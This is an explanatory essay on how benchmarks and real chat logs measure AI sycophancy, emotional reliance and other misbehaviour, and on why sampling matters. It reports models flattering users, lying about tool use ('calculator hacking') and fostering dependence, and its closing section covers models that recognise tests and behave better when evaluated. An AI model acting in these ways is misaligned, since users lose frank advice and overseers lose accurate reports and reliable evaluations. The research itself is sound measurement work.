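Pulipaka and colleagues object that ELEPHANT can count warranted warmth as sycophancy. FIGS therefore gives separate scores for yielding to the user and for failing to acknowledge the user's feelings. Eight recent models failed between 26% (Grok 4.6) and 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of its sycophancy scenarios, and GPT-6-Astra failed 27%. Of the failures the grader cited, 94% came after the model's first reply, so a test with a single forum post would have missed most of them. But the scenarios were written to provoke sycophancy,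 so these rates do not estimate how often it occurs in ordinary conversations.

### A random sample of Claude conversations

To estimate prevalence, Anthropic drew a random sample of 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. A classifier identified 37,657 of these, or about 6%, as conversations in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives. Requests for only facts or general opinions did not count.

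Health and wellness made up 27% of the guidance conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the conversations for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It rated 9% of all guidance conversations as sycophantic, and 25% of those about relationships.

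The prevalence of sycophantic relationship guidance is therefore

6% × 12% × 25% = 0.18%

or about 1,100 of the 639,000 conversations. Sycophantic guidance of every kind comes to 6% × 9%, or about 0.54%. Relationships made up an eighth of guidance conversations but a third of the sycophantic ones.

The study also shows that the topic with the highest failure rate may not be the one that produces the most failures. Conversations about spirituality had the highest sycophancy rate, 38%, but Anthropic focused on relationships when training its next models because they produced the most sycophantic conversations. Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations and had a 25% sycophancy rate, so spirituality must have made up less than about 8%. A benchmark with equal numbers of prompts for each topic would have shown spirituality as the larger problem.

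Anthropic suggests that the rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations was high (25%) partly because users push back more in them. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Sycophancy occurred in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. If those two rates applied to every topic, the extra pushback would add only about half a percentage point, far too little to explain the high rate. Anthropic's other suggestion, that Claude hears only one side of the story, seems more promising.

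The 0.18% figure is uncertain. Filtering for unique users gives less weight to people who use Claude often, so if they ask for relationship advice more than others do, the share of all conversations will be higher. The graders can also make mistakes, and Anthropic's staff checked by hand only a small subset of conversations that users had agreed to share. The results apply only to Claude's users, and the gaps in companies' own logs are a separate problem.

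Anthropic also tested newer models on conversations selected because earlier models had been sycophantic in them. Users had shared these conversations through the feedback button, and the newer models were asked to continue them. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. This is evidence of improvement in difficult cases, but it doesn't show that the 25% rate in ordinary relationship conversations has also halved.

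### Why the figures can't be subtracted

| Figure | Out of | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | Posters whom a Reddit community blamed | How often models clear someone the community blamed |
| 25% | Claude conversations seeking relationship guidance | How often Claude is sycophantic when people ask about relationships |
| 0.18% | All sampled Claude conversations | How much of Claude's use is sycophantic relationship guidance |

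The 25% is the most relevant of these figures for someone about to ask Claude about a partner. The 0.18% is low mainly because most people use Claude for other things.

The 42% and 25% figures would differ even if the models behaved identically, because the 42% covers only users who were at fault. The gap between them therefore can't be treated as the bias from using Reddit posts. Suppose Claude cleared 42% of at-fault users and was never sycophantic to anyone else. If 30% of the people asking about relationships were at fault, its sycophancy rate in relationship conversations would be 12.6%.

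The definitions also conflict. Suppose a user describes a quarrel and Claude replies that the partner is clearly in the wrong. ELEPHANT would count the reply as correct if the community had cleared the user, but Anthropic could count it as sycophantic because Claude reached a confident verdict after hearing one side. If Claude declined to judge a user whom the community had blamed, ELEPHANT's free-answer test would count that as clearing the user, while Anthropic might consider it good advice.

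The two studies also covered different models. The 42% is an average over eight models, mostly from 2024, that Cheng and colleagues tested in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only Claude model among them, cleared 45% of at-fault posters when it had to choose and 46% when it answered freely. Anthropic studied conversations from a year later on its consumer service, used a different grader, and included every turn of each conversation. Any of these differences could explain the gap between 46% and 25%, and some may have partly cancelled each other out.

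To measure the effect of sampling alone, researchers would have to run one model on both sets of prompts, through the same service, with the same grader and the same definition. OpenAI's harassment figures for GPT-5.5 came closer to this because they at least covered a single model.

### Emotional reliance on chatbots

Tests of emotional reliance have the same problem. Every prompt in INTIMA concerns companionship, so its scores measure how models respond to people who seek companionship, but not how many people seek it.

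*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. Most conversations had none, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The share of users is five times the share of messages, so a prevalence figure is hard to interpret unless readers know whether it refers to users or messages.

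In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will leave someone with false beliefs, with judgments that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. A severe risk of distorted beliefs, the most common severe form, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were much higher in personal areas such as relationships and lifestyle.

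About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. This figure measures how common such conversations are, not how often the model responds badly, because a vulnerable person may get a good response. A benchmark of prompts from vulnerable people could supply the failure rate. If a model responded badly to 10% of those prompts, about one conversation in 3,000 would include a bad response to a severely vulnerable user.

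The study measured potential effects because a transcript seldom shows what someone went on to believe or do. When real cases are this rare, false alarms can outnumber them, as they can for hate-speech detectors, so even a grader that is rarely wrong could overstate how common they are.

Sharma and colleagues also found that between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in conversations that users submitted as feedback. This could be a real trend, but the researchers note that a change in who chose to submit feedback could also explain it.

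### Harms that users do not notice or report

Prompts from online communities can exaggerate a problem, as in the examples so far. They can also hide one, because people post only about harms they recognise and are willing to discuss.

Suppose flattering advice from a chatbot damages the relationships of 1,000 people. If 2% of them realise that the chatbot contributed, and half of those write about it, there will be 10 posts. Suppose another 20 people receive an insulting reply. If all of them notice, and half write about it, there will also be 10 posts. A researcher who counted posts would conclude that the two problems were equally common, although the flattery affected fifty times as many people.

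Some evidence suggests that people often fail to recognise this sort of harm. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Those users might complain in an online community, but someone who still believes a conspiracy theory that the chatbot confirmed is less likely to.

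Naveed and Fain had 200 people each discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Participants rated the version that prioritised accuracy as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They did not rate the deliberately sycophantic versions significantly differently from the ordinary one. In a separate test, in which a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers, the most sycophantic version's final answers were correct on 8.7% of questions, compared with 81.9% for the accurate version. These results suggest that satisfied users are poor at detecting sycophancy, but they don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the ratings and accuracy scores came from different tasks.

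Users who notice sycophancy may be unusual. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed it because they already knew the subject, or because Claude or Gemini criticised work that ChatGPT had praised. Someone who asks only one chatbot about an unfamiliar subject has neither advantage, so a benchmark built from complaints about sycophancy would contain few prompts from the people most likely to be misled.

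ELEPHANT partly avoids this problem because its posters were describing quarrels, not complaining about chatbots, and other people judged who was at fault. It can therefore detect flattery that the person receiving it would have welcomed. But the posters had enough doubt to ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. People who never doubt themselves are less likely to post, and a model might respond to them differently.

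### Small shares of a very large number

Even a tiny share of a billion users is many people. If people had a billion chatbot conversations a week and Anthropic's rates applied, 1.8 million would contain sycophantic relationship guidance. Sharma and colleagues calculate that of 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort someone's beliefs.

This is a good reason not to dismiss a failure just because its percentage is small. But the calculation needs the failure's prevalence in real use, and a benchmark score can't replace that. Multiplying ELEPHANT's 42% by a billion conversations gives 420 million, but that would be the number of sycophantic conversations only if every conversation came from someone r/AmItheAsshole would blame.

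The number of conversations also doesn't show how many people are affected. The 1.8 million conversations could involve 1.8 million people once each, or 180,000 people ten times each. Someone who hears ten times in a week that their partner is to blame may well be worse off than someone who hears it once. Researchers would need to follow the same users over time to distinguish these cases, which a sample with one conversation per user doesn't allow.

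## When unrepresentative prompts are good evidence

ELEPHANT's 42% shows that AI models will clear people whom a community has blamed, but because the prompts were selected, it does not show how many conversations are sycophantic. Researchers draw four kinds of conclusion from behaviour benchmarks, and only some need a representative sample.

| Conclusion | What the prompts need |
|---|---|
| A failure can happen | One realistic prompt is enough |
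| A change of wording causes failures | The same prompts with and without the change |
| One model is worse than another | The real mix of prompts, unless the same model is worse on every kind |
| A failure happens at a given rate | A representative sample, or known chances of selection |

The case for selected prompts assumes that most benchmark research is not meant to measure how often problems occur in actual use. This is true of INTIMA, which was built to compare models. The objection is that benchmarks still report results as percentages, which readers easily mistake for rates in actual use, and that a company deciding which problem to fix first needs to know those rates.

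### Showing that a failure can happen

If a company says its chatbot never tells users to stop taking prescribed medication, a single conversation in which it does so proves the company wrong, no matter how the researcher found the prompt. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) explains that an unrepresentative subset can refute the belief that something is absent or universal, without supporting any wider conclusion about the population.

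A subset can also refute the belief that a failure is rare, but this takes many more cases than refuting the belief that it never happens. Five hundred failures are more than enough to refute "never", but out of 100 million conversations they prove only that the failure rate is at least 0.0005%.

One objection is that a clever researcher can make almost any model fail with a prompt nobody would send. This has less force against harvested prompts, because a real person had the problem, although rewriting the prompts may weaken that advantage. A second objection is that models answer partly at random, so a failure might appear once in thousands of attempts at the same prompt. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability.

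A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence. If a model passes all 368 prompts in a benchmark, its failure rate on prompts from the same source is probably below about 0.8%, but the result is little evidence of how it handles kinds of prompt that the source doesn't contain.

For finding failures, a variety of prompts matters more than matching the proportions found in real use. Senn (2022) quotes a 1938 paper on agricultural trials in which the statisticians Yates and Cochran said it could be useful to deliberately include sites with extreme conditions. They thought choosing sites non-randomly did harm only if it left out certain types of site and so narrowed the range of conditions. A benchmark builder looking for failures could reasonably follow the same advice when choosing prompts.

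### What "representative" means

Some disagreements about benchmarks come from the word "representative". The statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller reviewed its uses in four papers in 1979 and 1980. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard list the six meanings they found:

- unsupported praise for the data
- the absence of any force that favours some members of the population
- a miniature of the population, with every group in its correct proportion
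- typical or ideal examples
- coverage of the population's variety
- a vague term that the writer later replaces with a description of the sampling method

A miniature of a population can look very different from a sample with good coverage. INTIMA is designed for coverage, with nearly equal numbers of prompts for each behaviour, while a random sample of ChatGPT messages would be closer to a miniature.

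Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard checked 108 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021. About 61% appealed to coverage and 14% to the idea of a miniature, and a paper could do both. Readers therefore shouldn't assume that "representative" in such a paper means the dataset has realistic proportions. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, conclude that the word usually needs further explanation.

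Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, defends samples balanced on the relevant characteristics, however the researcher drew them. On this view, a well-balanced set of forum posts could count as representative. But it is hard to know which characteristics are relevant. A benchmark builder might balance posts by topic and author's age and still include too many from people who enjoy arguing.

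### Testing what causes a failure

A researcher can send a model each post twice, once as written and once with a request for reassurance added. Since the rest of the post stays the same, a consistent difference between the two sets of responses must come from the request. This assumes the comparison is fair even if the posts are unusual.

Epidemiologists debated a similar premise in 2013. In *Why representativeness should be avoided*, Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) accepted that opinion polls and public-health work may need representative samples, but called representativeness "not a reasonable aim for a scientific study". They pointed out that immunologists deliberately choose very unrepresentative hamsters. They argued that a representative sample supports statements about a particular population, while science looks for general ones.

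Elwood (2013), in *On representativeness*, largely agreed that studies of causes don't need representative samples. He gave the example of UK Biobank, a large health study. Only about 5.5% of the people approached joined, but researchers can still make valid comparisons among the volunteers. However, he wrote that representativeness is "critical" when a study measures how common something is.

Nohr and Olsen (2013), in *Epidemiologists have debated representativeness for more than 40 years*, also sided mostly with Rothman and colleagues. But they pointed out that the strength of an effect can differ between populations because it depends on how common the other contributing causes are, and this matters for benchmarks.

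When Huang and colleagues added a line asking for reassurance, sycophancy rose on both forum posts and unsupported statements, so the line would raise the average for any mixture of the two. A line expressing distress raised sycophancy on the posts but slightly lowered it on the statements, so whether it raised or lowered the average would depend on the mixture.

Selection causes more trouble when researchers compare different posts instead of two versions of the same post. *Generalization from self-selected epidemiological studies* (Keiding, 2016) describes a 1985 study of pregnant volunteers in which smokers appeared to be 72% as fertile as non-smokers. The study included only planned pregnancies. Accidental pregnancies tend to happen to the most fertile women, so if smokers had more accidental pregnancies, leaving them out would make smokers look less fertile than they were.

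The researchers calculated how much difference this could make. They imagined a population in which smokers and non-smokers were equally fertile, 30% of pregnancies were accidental, and smokers were 1.5 times as likely as non-smokers to have an accidental pregnancy. In that population, a study of planned pregnancies would put smokers' fertility at 91% of non-smokers'. Selection could therefore explain part of the observed difference, but probably not all of it.

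ELEPHANT found that models judged posters who mentioned a husband or boyfriend not at fault more often than those who mentioned a wife or girlfriend. The two groups may post about different disputes, which could explain the difference without any bias in the models. A researcher could test this by changing "husband" to "wife" in the same posts.

The epidemiologists Stang and Jöckel argued that representative samples help in studying effects that vary between groups. Rothman, Hatch and Gallacher (2014), in *Representativeness is not helpful in studying heterogeneity of effects across subgroups*, replied that a study should be designed to examine each subgroup. Their reply seems right for benchmarks. If 1% of real messages come from people in crisis, a representative sample of 1,000 would include only about ten such messages, too few to measure how a change of wording affects the responses.

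However, measuring an effect in each group isn't enough to estimate it in the population. Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani (2025), in *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms*, argue that Rothman and colleagues conflated estimating an effect in a particular population with understanding what the effect depends on. A deliberately varied sample is often better for understanding what the effect depends on, but researchers can use it to estimate the population effect only if they also know how common each relevant characteristic is in the population.

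### Comparing models on the same prompts

Comparisons between models rest on the premise that if every model answers the same prompts, any bias in the prompts affects them all equally and cancels out. This often fails. Let *d* be the difference between two models' failure rates on one kind of prompt, and *w* that kind's share of real use. The overall difference is

Σ (*w* × *d*)

If one model does better on every kind of prompt, it comes out ahead in any mix. If its lead is also about the same size on every kind, the overall gap hardly changes with the mix. But if each model does better on some kinds, the ranking can depend on the mix.

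INTIMA's public leaderboard, the *AI-Companionship Leaderboard*, is a good example. A model scores higher if it encourages companionship in a larger share of its responses, and lower scores count as better because the benchmark is about the risk of dependency. The overall score is the equally weighted average of four category scores. The last row below instead applies invented weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to the categories in the order shown.

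| Category | Claude-Sonnet | o3-mini | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant traits | 78.3 | 88.1 | −9.8 |
| Relationship and intimacy | 72.0 | 84.9 | −12.9 |
| Emotional investment | 61.7 | 71.7 | −10.0 |
| User vulnerabilities | 91.7 | 53.6 | +38.1 |
| **Equal weights** | 75.9 | 74.6 | +1.3 |
| **Invented weights** | 74.4 | 80.4 | −6.0 |

Claude-Sonnet looks slightly worse than o3-mini with equal weights, but better with the invented weights. It encourages companionship less often in three of the categories, but much more often when users disclose personal difficulties.

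The two models swap places when vulnerabilities make up about 22% of the total weight, if the other three categories share the rest equally. Vulnerabilities account for 84 of the 368 prompts, or about 23%, so counting every prompt equally would leave the models almost level. So the ranking depends on how often people who seek companionship from a chatbot talk about their difficulties, which INTIMA was not built to measure.

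The small overall gap is also uncertain because, with this many prompts, chance alone could produce a gap of about 6 points between two equally good models. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), which used INTIMA's measures with a panel of three automatic judges, notes that the original evaluation relied on one judge and one sample. The 38-point difference on vulnerabilities is far too large to be due to chance, although a different judge might change it.

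Some of the leaderboard's rankings hold however the categories are weighted. Gemma-3 has the highest score in all four categories, so it always ranks worst of the six models. Phi-4 scores lower than o3-mini in every category. Of the 15 possible pairs of models, 8 have the same order in all four categories, and the order of the other 7 depends on the weights. This check covers only the mix of categories, so a different mix of prompts within a category, or different wording, could still change the order.

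Researchers can run the same test on benchmarks of ability. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) applied 100,000 sets of random weights to the prompts in several benchmarks. On ANLI, a test of logical inference, the top two models swapped places under about half of the sets. On a set of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, models almost never swapped places. Random weights may not resemble any real pattern of use, but a ranking that stays the same under nearly all of them would probably stay the same if the mix of prompts changed.

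*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) used more realistic mixes of prompts, including one based on the questions people ask on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. A leaderboard could stay broadly the same while some pairs of models swapped places. A benchmark may therefore be good enough to separate strong models from weak ones but not to choose between two close competitors.

Rankings can still be more reliable than scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) examines ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Error rates on ImageNet are a poor guide to error rates on other images, but models that do better on it also tend to do better on other image tests. It isn't clear that the same is true of behaviour. A company could train a model to discourage romance while remaining very warm towards people in distress, and the model's rank would then depend on the prompts.

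Benchmark builders can report which parts of a ranking stay the same when the weights change. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) recalculated its leaderboard under several scoring rules and found that the same four models stayed at the top and the same two at the bottom under every combined rule it tried. Those rules reweighted its measures rather than its prompts, but the same approach would work for prompts.

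### Estimating rates and rare failures

Keiding notes that nobody in the epidemiology debate questioned the need for representative information when measuring how common a disease is. Schooling and Jones (2014), in *Is representativeness the right question?*, add that such studies need regular updates because populations change. Chatbots and the ways people use them probably change faster than patterns of heart disease, so a rate estimated from last year's conversations may already be wrong.

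Defenders of selected prompts have a good reply when the failure is rare, because a random sample may not contain it at all. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that a random sample of 1 million includes at least one case is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

Suppose an AI model fails in 1 in 10 million conversations. A researcher who checked a million random conversations and found no failures could conclude only that the rate was probably below about 3 in a million, which is thirty times the true rate. If people had a billion conversations a week, the researcher couldn't rule out 3,000 failures a week, when the true number was 100.

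Survey statisticians can collect more rare cases and still estimate a rate. They oversample the groups where they expect to find those cases and record each unit's chance of selection. The result is still a probability sample, and as Chasalow and Levy explain, researchers can use these chances to weight the data.

Suppose a company has 100 million conversations, of which 1,000 contain a certain failure, and can grade 200,000. A simple random sample would contain about two failures. If an automatic screen flags 1 million conversations as risky, including 900 of the failures, the company could instead grade 100,000 flagged conversations and 100,000 of the other 99 million.

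| Group | Conversations | Failures | Chance of selection | Expected failures in sample | Each one counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1 million | 900 | 1 in 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Not flagged | 99 million | 100 | 1 in 990 | 0.1 | 990 |

The company would have about 90 failures to study instead of two. The raw failure rate in the sample would be about 45 times too high, but the weights correct this, since 90 × 10 + 0.1 × 990 is about 1,000. The typical error in the estimated total would be about 330 failures, compared with about 700 for a simple random sample of the same size.

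Most of the remaining error comes from the failures the screen missed. About nine times in ten, the sample would contain none of them and the estimate would be around 900. The remaining samples would usually contain one, and the estimate would be about 1,900. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same danger in a related method, importance sampling, which makes a model produce failures more often and then reweights the results. If the altered model seldom produces some kinds of failure, the few that appear get very large weights and the estimate becomes unstable.

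Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of responses needed to estimate how often a model fails. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), estimates from 1,000 responses mostly matched those from 10,000 ordinary responses on a benchmark of harmful requests. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unaltered and repeatedly shift effort towards partly written responses that seem likely to end in failure. Both methods estimate how often a model fails when it answers given prompts many times, but they can't measure how often users send such prompts, so they don't correct a biased choice of prompts.

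Collecting prompts from forums may also produce more failures than a random sample would. But without known chances of selection, nobody can tell how many conversations a forum post represents, and weighting the posts can't correct for conversations that had no chance of being posted.

Benchmark builders can at least know each post's chance of selection at the steps they control. INTIMA could have kept its 53 detailed accounts and added a random tenth of the other 645 posts its search returned, counting each added post ten times in any estimate. That would have supported conclusions about all 698 posts, though not about everyone who seeks companionship from ChatGPT.

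## Chat logs as a source of prompts

A benchmark builder can take prompts from logs of real chatbot conversations instead of forum posts. A log preserves what someone typed and the turns that came before, so the builder doesn't have to guess how a forum post would have been worded as a message to a chatbot. But nobody outside the companies that run the chatbots can sample all conversations, and even the companies leave some out. Each set of logs contains conversations that users agreed to share, chose to publish or did not withhold, and those users may differ from everyone else.

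### WildChat: free access in return for consent

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes the chat log used in several of the studies discussed so far. The researchers offered free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 through two public web pages. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to accept a data collection agreement and then confirm in a second window that the researchers could publish their data. The researchers collected about a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses between April 2023 and May 2024.

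The pages were on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models and demonstrations, and Zhao and colleagues think most visitors were probably connected to the IT industry. Ai2, the research institute that hosts the dataset's website, also describes the users as mainly developers and people in IT. Neither cites a survey of the users, and the conversations look less technical than these descriptions suggest. In a sample of 1,000, an automatic classifier labelled 6.7% of English-language openings as coding and 61.9% as "assisting or creative writing".

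Free access probably also attracted people who could not easily use ChatGPT. Judging by their internet addresses, about 30% of users were in Russia, China and Hong Kong, where OpenAI did not offer the service. Others may have come from Reddit, because people shared the link on subreddits. WildChat is therefore not a fully independent check on a benchmark built from Reddit.

Anonymity may have encouraged conversations that people would avoid on a site that required registration. At least one of two automatic detectors flagged 10.5% of users' messages as toxic, and 88.5% of the messages that OpenAI's detector flagged were sexual. A small group can send many of these messages. One jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions, appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. The proposal described earlier, to weight categories of harmful request by how common they are in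 WildChat, would give sexual requests too much weight if WildChat attracted more of them than ordinary services do.

### Conversations that users published

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and the AI search service Perplexity let users create a public link to a conversation. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, for these links. They collected 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025. About 72% came from ChatGPT and fewer than 1% from Claude.

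Yan and colleagues argue that this method avoids a weakness of logs like WildChat. People may behave differently when they know that researchers are recording them (an observer effect). If they decide to share a conversation only after it has ended, that decision can't have influenced what they typed.

WildChat's users consented before they sent their first message, so the chatbot's reply could not affect whether the first exchange entered the log. ShareChat's users chose which conversations to share after seeing the replies, which may have influenced their choice. If a chatbot failed in 10% of conversations, and people were three times as likely to share a successful conversation as a failed one, only 3.6% of the shared conversations would contain a failure.

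Yan and colleagues acknowledge this self-selection, and expect their collection to favour successful, interesting or novel conversations over mundane and failed ones. Some failures could instead be over-represented, since people like to show outrageous answers to friends. Observer effects can also remain even when users share conversations only afterwards. Someone who tries to make Grok say something shocking so that they can post it on X is performing for an audience from the first message.

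Toxicity rates offer no support for the idea that observer effects are a bigger problem than selective sharing. OpenAI's detector flagged 2.9% of users' messages in ShareChat and 6.05% in WildChat. If being recorded had made WildChat's users much more polite, we might expect WildChat to have the lower rate. Yan and colleagues attribute ShareChat's lower rate to users sharing conversations they consider appropriate or valuable. WildChat's anonymity could also explain the difference, so the comparison is not conclusive.

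Selection matters less if a benchmark builder keeps only the users' messages and has a new model write the replies. A prompt from a conversation that someone shared because ChatGPT was unusually funny may get an ordinary reply from another model. But different models often fail on similar prompts, so some of the bias would probably remain. A company could measure it by comparing shared conversations with a random sample of unshared ones from the same users.

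ShareChat's conversations are also longer, averaging 4.62 turns compared with 2.54 in WildChat. This makes them useful for studying failures that develop gradually. However, longer conversations may be more likely to contain something worth sharing, so ShareChat's average doesn't show how long people usually talk to chatbots.

### Companies' private logs

Companies can sample from far more conversations than outside researchers can, as Anthropic did for its study of personal guidance. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations from OpenAI's consumer service. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of them. Non-work use grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, also divides messages by intention. In 49%, people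 asked for information or advice, in 40% they wanted the chatbot to produce something, and the other 11% usually involved personal reflection, exploration or play.

The study also shows that forum posts can be a misleading guide to what people do with chatbots. An article in *Harvard Business Review*, based on posts from sites such as Reddit and Quora, had ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. In the ChatGPT sample, relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. The categories don't match exactly, and someone may seek comfort in a message that a classifier labels as health. Even so, the forum posts probably reflected which uses people wanted to discuss more than which were most common.

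These samples have gaps too. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news summary of the study, the messages came only from logged-in adults on consumer plans, so they can't show how teenagers use ChatGPT. That would matter for a benchmark of emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which extends the usage figures to September 2026, leaves out business accounts and the coding agent Codex, so OpenAI says the data probably underrepresents business and technical use.

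For their safety forecasts, Williams and colleagues excluded still more, including temporary chats. Someone who wants to discuss an affair may well open a temporary chat first. If temporary chats made up 5% of relationship conversations, and a model failed on 40% of them compared with 25% of the rest, leaving them out would lower the measured rate by

0.05 × (40% − 25%) = 0.75 percentage points

A benchmark built from online communities may miss more than 99.9% of conversations. If the failure rates in the missed and included conversations differed by 15 points, the benchmark's error would be almost 15 points. Companies could help outsiders judge what is missing from their chat logs by publishing the share of traffic that each exclusion removes.

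The largest differences between public and private logs may come from who uses each service. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) classifies 37,845 Australian conversations from a larger release of WildChat, which runs to July 2025, and compares the results with OpenAI's worldwide figures for individual accounts. ShareChat uses similar topic groups, so the table includes its figures too.

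| Topic | OpenAI's private logs | WildChat, Australia | ShareChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 28.1% | 33.2% | 10.1% |
| Practical guidance | 28.8% | 14.7% | 8.4% |
| Self-expression | 7.5% | 16.7% | 8.1% |

The ShareChat figures are averages across five platforms, including Perplexity, which is mainly a search service. This helps explain why 39.6% of requests were for information, leaving a smaller share for everything else. Different models also classified the requests. But much of the advice that behaviour benchmarks test would fall under practical guidance, and its share was only half as large in the Australian part of WildChat as in OpenAI's logs.

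Ma and colleagues suggest that some of the differences may reflect how Australians use ChatGPT. They found that 61.1% of the Australian conversations were related to work, compared with 37.3% in OpenAI's figures. However, they also classified WildChat samples from four other countries, and the work share was above OpenAI's figure in all of them, from 40.9% in the United Kingdom to 83.8% in China. This suggests that the gap has more to do with WildChat or the classification than with Australia. For example, their definition of work included academic tasks, which would widen the gap if OpenAI's definition was narrower.

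### Forecasting failures from real conversations

Logs also allow a company to estimate how often a new model will fail before anyone uses it. Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
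3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions and calculate how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way, and compare the results with the forecast.

The earlier turns still contain the old model's replies, so the method doesn't show how the new model and a user would influence each other over a whole conversation. In preliminary tests, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

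The researchers tested the method on OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to lying about the use of tools. For comparison, they used OpenAI's difficult prompts, chosen because earlier models had failed on them.

Both methods made predictions for 13 cases in which the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were on extremism, where neither model failed on any prompt, so the results gave no direction. Without those three cases, the scores would be 9 out of 10 and 7 out of 10. If we include smaller changes, deployment simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. Deployment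 simulation seems to be the better method, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

Even when the difficult prompts showed the right direction of a change, they could badly misrepresent its size. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate on difficult prompts about non-violent crime fell from 7.7% to zero. In real use, the rate fell from 13.2 to 11.4 failures per 100,000 replies.

A much simpler forecast was harder to beat. Williams and colleagues also compared deployment simulation with the assumption that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but it was not better overall. It did best where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, winning in 8 of 11 categories. Five of the forecasts, in incidents per 100,000 replies, show how much the results varied:

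| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI could have used the method to predict that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often. But the method missed a large rise in replies that encourage emotional reliance, the behaviour most relevant to companionship benchmarks. Its worst prediction, for calculator hacking, was off by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do sums but behaves as though it had searched for something.

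To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 reply again to messages from its own conversations. If the rate of misbehaviour differed between the new replies and the originals, the choice of conversations couldn't be the cause. Most of the largest errors came from technical differences between the simulation and the real service. Without these, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. For a company with recent logs, reproducing the service accurately may therefore matter more than refining the sample.

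The researchers registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release but before looking at the results. They also corrected errors in the comparison figures after seeing the outcomes.

### Whether models recognise the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. Williams and colleagues showed complete conversations and test runs to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it which were evaluations. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones.

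The traditional tests included coding tasks, mathematics problems and scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming. Many had obvious signs of being tests, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". They did not include personal dilemmas from forums, which might be harder for a model to identify as tests. But a prompt that ends with "AITA?" and has no conversation before it could be easy to recognise. A benchmark builder could check this by mixing harvested prompts with log prompts and asking a model to tell them apart.

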